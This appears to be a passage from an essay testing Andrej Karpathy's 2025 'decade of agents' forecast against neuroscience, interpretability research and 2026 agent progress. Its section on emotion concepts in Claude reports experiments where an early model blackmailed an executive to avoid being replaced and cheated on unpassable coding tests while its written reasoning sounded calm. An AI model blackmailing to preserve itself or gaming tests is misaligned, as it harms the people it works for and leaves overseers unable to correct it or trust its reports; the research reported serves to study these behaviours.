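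Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate what people have written on the internet. Karpathy calls this pre-training "our crappy evolution" and calls the resulting models ghosts, imperfect copies distilled from humanity's documents.

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Karpathy compared the pressures that shape animal minds and LLMs. Animals had to survive in a dangerous world among allies and rivals, and evolution gave them fear, anger, disgust and curiosity. LLMs first learn to imitate text. RL then rewards them for completing tasks, and companies keep the versions that users like. Karpathy thinks this leaves a model with an urge to guess what the task's grader will reward and a craving for the average user's upvote, which makes it flatter people.

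By this account, LLMs have something like drives, but not an animal's. They also have a sort of steering subsystem, but it is outside the model, in the developers' choice of tasks and graders, and it stops when training stops. An animal's reward system is inside the animal and keeps working wherever it goes. This matters for the lasting memory Karpathy wants, because a model that kept learning while in use would need some way to tell good results from bad ones when no developer was grading them.

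The lack of animal emotions in language models may not be a defect. Karpathy allows that these "ghosts", as he calls them, may relate to animals as planes do to birds, and a plane flies without feathers or flapping. He also thinks developers could gradually make the models more animal-like, and he recommends borrowing the ideas of curiosity, fun and intrinsic motivation. He holds these views with "double digit percent uncertainty".

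The comparison with planes works better for some drives than others. A coding assistant loses nothing by having no fear of spiders. Lacking curiosity may matter more, because a system that explores only when someone rewards it for exploring may never make unexpected discoveries. So having no amygdala isn't by itself a flaw in LLMs. To show that it is, one has to name something useful that an emotion does and check whether the model can do it another way.

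### The man who couldn't choose his socks

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, suggested one such use in November 2025. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man spoke well and did fine on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made terrible financial decisions.

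Sutskever thinks emotions may adjust people's value function, the running estimate of future reward that dopamine cells seem to draw on. He expects value functions to help LLMs too. When Patel said that half-finished solutions are hard to judge, Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

He didn't claim that AI needs emotions. He said that anything you can do with a value function you can also do without one, only more slowly, and that pre-training might supply whatever the man had lost, though this isn't obvious. He also pointed out that emotions are simple, which makes them useful in many situations but sometimes wrong, as hunger can be when food is always available.

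Sutskever didn't name the patient, but the story closely resembles that of Elliot, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in the 1990s. Elliot had damage to the lower middle part of his prefrontal cortex after surgeons removed a tumour. If he is the patient, the case provides little evidence about the amygdala. It points instead to a gap in the prefrontal cortex, which Karpathy had already ticked off for step-by-step reasoning, because Elliot could still reason that way.

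### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Researchers at Anthropic have since tested whether emotions of any kind affect what an LLM does. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model the company released less than three weeks before Karpathy's interview came out. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, took 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, without using the word itself. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average over all emotions:

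v(emotion) = mean activity for that emotion − mean activity for all emotions

After some cleanup, this left one pattern per emotion. The patterns respond to meaning as well as emotional words. When a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" pattern was stronger for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000.

The researchers then added or subtracted patterns while the model worked. They had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77 percent of the time after the first change and 15 percent after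 the second.

The effects were larger in two tests of bad behavior. In one, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Adding some "desperate" raised this to 72 percent, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

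The other experiment used seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The cheating rate rose from about 5 percent with "desperate" strongly subtracted to about 70 percent with it strongly added. The model's written reasoning could sound calm while it cheated, so a reader would not have noticed anything wrong.

The researchers changed the patterns directly, so these experiments are good evidence that the patterns influence behavior. But the patterns differ from human emotions. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas these patterns mostly follow whatever matters for the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting mood and didn't find one, though the model can use earlier text. The model also uses the same patterns for itself, the user and fictional characters. The study doesn't address whether the model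 feels anything. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, by Stanford's Luo Lab, a neurobiology group, calls it debatable whether such work can teach us about emotion in biological brains.

Karpathy's claim that these parts are missing is therefore only partly right. LLMs learned working concepts of emotion from human text, and these concepts affect their choices, which partly supports Sutskever's guess about pre-training. But in Byrnes's terms, the concepts belong to the learning subsystem. They influence what LLMs do next but aren't the reward used in training, so LLMs still lack an innate system to train them.

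### Can engineers skip the cerebellum?

The cerebellum sits under the back of the brain. It takes up about a tenth of the brain's volume but contains roughly 80 percent of its neurons. Karpathy said it may not matter to cognition and that engineers could perhaps "skip some of it". Neuroscientists long thought its role was to make movement smooth and well timed, and damage to it does make people clumsy and unsteady.

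In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients with disease confined to the cerebellum. Many had trouble with planning, switching between tasks, abstract reasoning and spatial memory. Some spoke flatly or ungrammatically, and some became emotionally blunted or behaved inappropriately. The problems were worse after damage to the back of the cerebellum than after damage to the front, which is more involved in movement, so clumsiness during the tests is a less likely explanation. Later studies of adults with cerebellar strokes have often found milder effects.

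Brain scans are consistent with this. In a 2011 study, Randy Buckner and colleagues scanned 1,000 people at rest and matched each part of the cerebellum to the area of cortex whose activity rose and fell with it. Most of the cerebellum matched areas involved in thinking, and a smaller part matched areas involved in movement. Scans alone can't show that thinking depends on the cerebellum, so the patients are stronger evidence.

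A few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2015 doctors in China described one such person, a 24-year-old woman who had gone to hospital with dizziness. She had not spoken intelligibly until she was six or walked on her own until seven, and she was still unsteady, with slightly slurred speech. She was married and had a daughter. Jonathan Keleher, an American whom Schmahmann has studied, had an office job and lived on his own at 33, after years of deliberate training in skills that most children just pick up.

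Karpathy was probably wrong that the cerebellum doesn't matter to thought, but he may still be right that engineers can do without a copy. A brain that grows up without a cerebellum can learn much of what the cerebellum would have done, but slowly and less well. In the leading theory, the cerebellum also learns by correcting its predictions when they turn out wrong, and LLMs already learn from prediction errors throughout pre-training. They lack the cerebellum's fast correction of a moving body, but only a robot would need that, not a chatbot.

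## From missing parts to a "decade of agents"

About three minutes into the interview, Karpathy told Patel that he thought working agents would take ten years. He didn't mention the brain when he explained this estimate, and he listed the brain parts about sixteen minutes after giving it.

### How he got to ten years

"Decade of agents" was a retort to people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy told Patel that an agent should be like an employee or intern you would hire. He used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex every day and found them extremely impressive, but he didn't think they could do an intern's job. They weren't intelligent enough or multimodal enough, meaning that they handled images, sound and video less well than text. They also couldn't operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and they lacked continual learning.

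Patel asked why this should take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy answered that the problems were tractable but still difficult, and that he had spent about 15 years watching how predictions by people in AI turned out. When he averaged it all out, he said, it "just feels like a decade."

Karpathy thinks the field has tried to get "the full thing" too early several times. In the years after 2013, much of the field trained neural networks to play video games, which he now considers a misstep. His own work at OpenAI included an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random clicking almost never earned a reward, so the agent had very little to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of a language model, which can already interpret much of what is on the page.

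Karpathy couldn't have derived a date from the list of brain parts anyway. The transformer appeared in 2017, and OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to write long reasoning traces, in September 2024. If each new part takes seven years, the four that Karpathy left unresolved or only partly resolved would take 28 years in sequence, or seven if laboratories worked on them all at once. There is also no reason to think the parts are equally hard.

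It is a little unclear what is supposed to exist at the end of the decade. Patel's title refers to AGI, while Karpathy was talking about agents. Mowshowitz considered ten years "an eternity" for agents but found it less strange for full AGI, and he guessed that what Karpathy calls an agent must be more or less an AGI. Karpathy's later posts fit that reading. He wrote that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* He also described himself as five to ten times more pessimistic than the guests at a San Francisco AI party. Mowshowitz pointed out that these guests must then expect AGI within one or two years.

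### The 1989 network and nanochat

Karpathy had two more specific reasons to expect slow progress. The first came from an experiment a few years ago, when he rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He kept the old data and applied 33 years of better algorithms, which halved the error. To reduce it much further, he needed ten times as much training data and then much longer training. He concluded that algorithms, data, hardware and software all have to improve together, and that none contributes much more than the others.

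This illustrates that algorithms need data and computing power, but it is weak evidence about the speed of progress. LeCun's network already read about 95 percent of the digits correctly, so little error was left to remove. Many later inventions also can't help much with only a few thousand small images. The transformer, for example, helps mainly when there is a lot of data.

Mowshowitz doubts that everything has to improve together. He imagines developers stuck with GPT-3's 2020 architecture but able to use current techniques and budgets for everything else. He clearly expects them to get a far better model than GPT-3, because extra effort elsewhere can make up for one weak part. He also finds it "rather crazy" to expect AI to change about as much from 2025 to 2035 as it did from 2015 to 2025, given how much more money is going in and how much AI already helps with AI research. Karpathy,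 however, brought up 2015 to guess what neural networks will look like in ten years, which doesn't commit him to a constant rate of progress.

His second reason does imply something about the rate. Nanochat is about 8,000 lines of code and took him a little over a month. He wrote most of it with autocomplete. Agents helped with routine code. They also helped translate one component into Rust, a programming language he was fairly new to, because he had a working Python version and tests to check the result. On the rest, they misread his code, added needless error handling and used outdated functions, and he decided they weren't worth the trouble.

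Patel pointed out that most stories about an AI explosion start with AI automating AI research. Karpathy agreed, and said his timelines were longer because the models were bad at writing code that nobody had written before, which is what AI researchers are trying to produce. Mowshowitz accepted this as evidence for longer timelines, although he suspected that Karpathy has unusually high standards and works on problems unusually poorly suited to the models.

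### What one counts, and what one can date

Some of the disagreement was about what "agent" means. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about LLMs, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he heard the interview. He defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, and coding agents of that kind already existed. He agreed with Karpathy that agents able to replace a person and learn continually definitely weren't coming in 2025.

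Mowshowitz's "type mismatch" complaint suggests using a checklist of capabilities instead of brain parts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published one the same month in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and take ten broad abilities from a theory that psychologists developed from decades of intelligence tests. Each ability is worth ten points, for a total of 100. GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 57.

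GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. So this list, which contains no brain parts, has a gap in the same place as Karpathy's. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide such a gap, since a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia. They also think developers use long context windows to mask the lack of long-term memory.

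GPT-5 gained 30 points on GPT-4 in 29 months. As a crude projection, gaining the remaining 43 points at that pace would take until early 2029. But both models scored zero on memory storage, the item Karpathy cares about most, so the projection can't show when that will improve.

Bang Liu and colleagues kept the brain comparison in their survey *Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (2025), which came out half a year before the interview. They split each brain region into functions and graded each function on a three-level scale, from well developed to largely unexplored in AI research. In the frontal lobe, they gave planning the middle grade and inhibitory control and cognitive flexibility the lowest. These grades describe the coding models' behavior on nanochat better than Karpathy's single tick for the prefrontal cortex. However, they measure how far researchers have explored a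 function and, like his ticks, have no dates attached.

### December 2025

Two months after the interview, Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents. "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer," he wrote on 26 December, in a post that Weichart (2026) reproduces in *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape*. He described a "powerful alien tool" that had been handed around without a manual. In November he wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80 percent of it, according to The Decoder in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

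In July, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, using Karpathy as his opening example. He gives most of the credit to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. As far as he can tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or the other supposed blockers. Developers had trained bigger models with more data and more RL, and the models had become less likely to make a mistake on any one step.

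Simple arithmetic shows why this could feel so sudden. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 37 percent of such tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish 90 percent. Somewhere in between, delegating the task becomes quicker than doing it yourself.

If Wiblin is right, the agents became useful without any new brain part. That counts against reading the list as a set of prerequisites, and it is roughly what Mowshowitz meant by working around a weak component. Mowshowitz also wrote in October 2025 that 2026 might be the proper year of the agent, which looks like a good prediction.

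Karpathy still complained often about the agents. In January he said they made the conceptual errors of a hasty junior developer and didn't ask questions when they were confused. In March, in No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he compared working with one to talking to a brilliant PhD student and a ten-year-old at once. Models that could work for hours on a programming task still told the same joke about atoms as they had years earlier.

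In October he had withheld the word "intern" from agents, but by spring he was using it. "Right now the agents are like interns," he said at an investor's event, in a transcript he posted as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*. His example was an agent that had helped him build an app where people signed in with Google and paid through Stripe. The agent matched payments to users by email address, so anyone whose Google and Stripe addresses differed might not have received what they had paid for. A human intern might make the same mistake, but would probably remember the correction the following week.

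At the same event he gave a new explanation of what AI gets good at. Laboratories can train a model hard on anything they can check automatically, and they put the most effort into what they care about, such as code. This explains the timing of the coding agents better than a list of brain parts does. It also explains one failure that had persisted since nanochat. When he asked models to keep simplifying a tiny training program, they "just couldn't", and he suspects that RL does not reward elegant code, or does not reward it well.

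### The four gaps a year later

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to Karpathy's question about whom you would hire. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It tests agents on real freelance projects, many in design, animation, architecture or audio, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for its own Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

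The odds of success rose from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, a 27-fold increase in roughly a year. Another increase of that size would bring the success rate to about 95 percent. I wouldn't rely on that figure, since progress on one test can easily speed up or stall, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of this work needs another nine years.

These projects provide evidence about three of the four gaps Karpathy named. They require intelligence, and many of them involve pictures, sound or three-dimensional models. They are weaker evidence about computer use, because an agent can often write a program that produces the file without using the design software. They provide almost no evidence about continual learning, because an agent doesn't have to remember one project to do the next.

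AI agents still do badly at jobs that run for months. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs put under an AI manager called Mona. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for the day's food. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés with human owners fail too, and the best models have improved since Wiblin recorded this in July. But he thinks it is hard to train models for such work, because the results of a decision may not show up for weeks.

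Continual learning has progressed least. Karpathy said in March that developers can easily change what is in a context window, but that changing a model's weights without damaging its other abilities is still a developing science. Agents in 2026 mostly work around this with longer contexts and better notes.

### AI research and the ten years

Karpathy's doubts about AI research have held up less well. By March he had built AutoResearch, a setup in which an agent changes the training code for a small language model, runs it, keeps the change if it lowers the error, and repeats. Karpathy had two decades of experience and had already tuned the code by hand, and he didn't expect much, but overnight the agent found settings he had missed. Tuning is easier than writing the unusual code in nanochat, because researchers can tell from a single number whether a change has helped, but much AI research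 consists of such experiments.

In May he went to Anthropic to do this on a much larger scale. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, he joined the pre-training team to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. Seven months earlier, he had said his timelines were long partly because the models were weak at this kind of work.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is close to a direct test of what Karpathy doubted, and within 13 months the result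 went against him.

His 15 years of watching predictions fail also look less useful now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI most, and AI experts also expected progress to be slower than it was. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

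AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd says you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. That multiplies their timelines by one to three, whereas Karpathy's remark about the party guests implies multiplying by five to ten. The comparison is rough because Todd looked at short-term forecasts, mostly of test scores and revenue, while Karpathy was talking about when AGI will arrive. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

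Karpathy doesn't seem to have publicly revised his ten-year estimate. The transcript he posted in April contains no new date, and in March he called the long-term future really hard to forecast. He did reverse his view on whether coding agents work, but that is a smaller claim than the one about an AI that could take over an employee's job. Wiblin therefore overstates the change when he says Karpathy "completely reversed his view". Karpathy's silence about the date is hard to interpret, because two months before he joined Anthropic, he said on No Priors that people inside such companies can't say certain things.

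If nine years of work in Karpathy's ten-year forecast remained in October 2026, and all of it went twice as fast, in line with METR's estimate, it would take four and a half years, until the spring of 2031. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and nobody has shown that research on continual learning has sped up in the same way. Wiblin brought his own timelines forward by only about a year over the first half of 2026, and still thinks there is a real chance that the transition will last until the mid-2030s.
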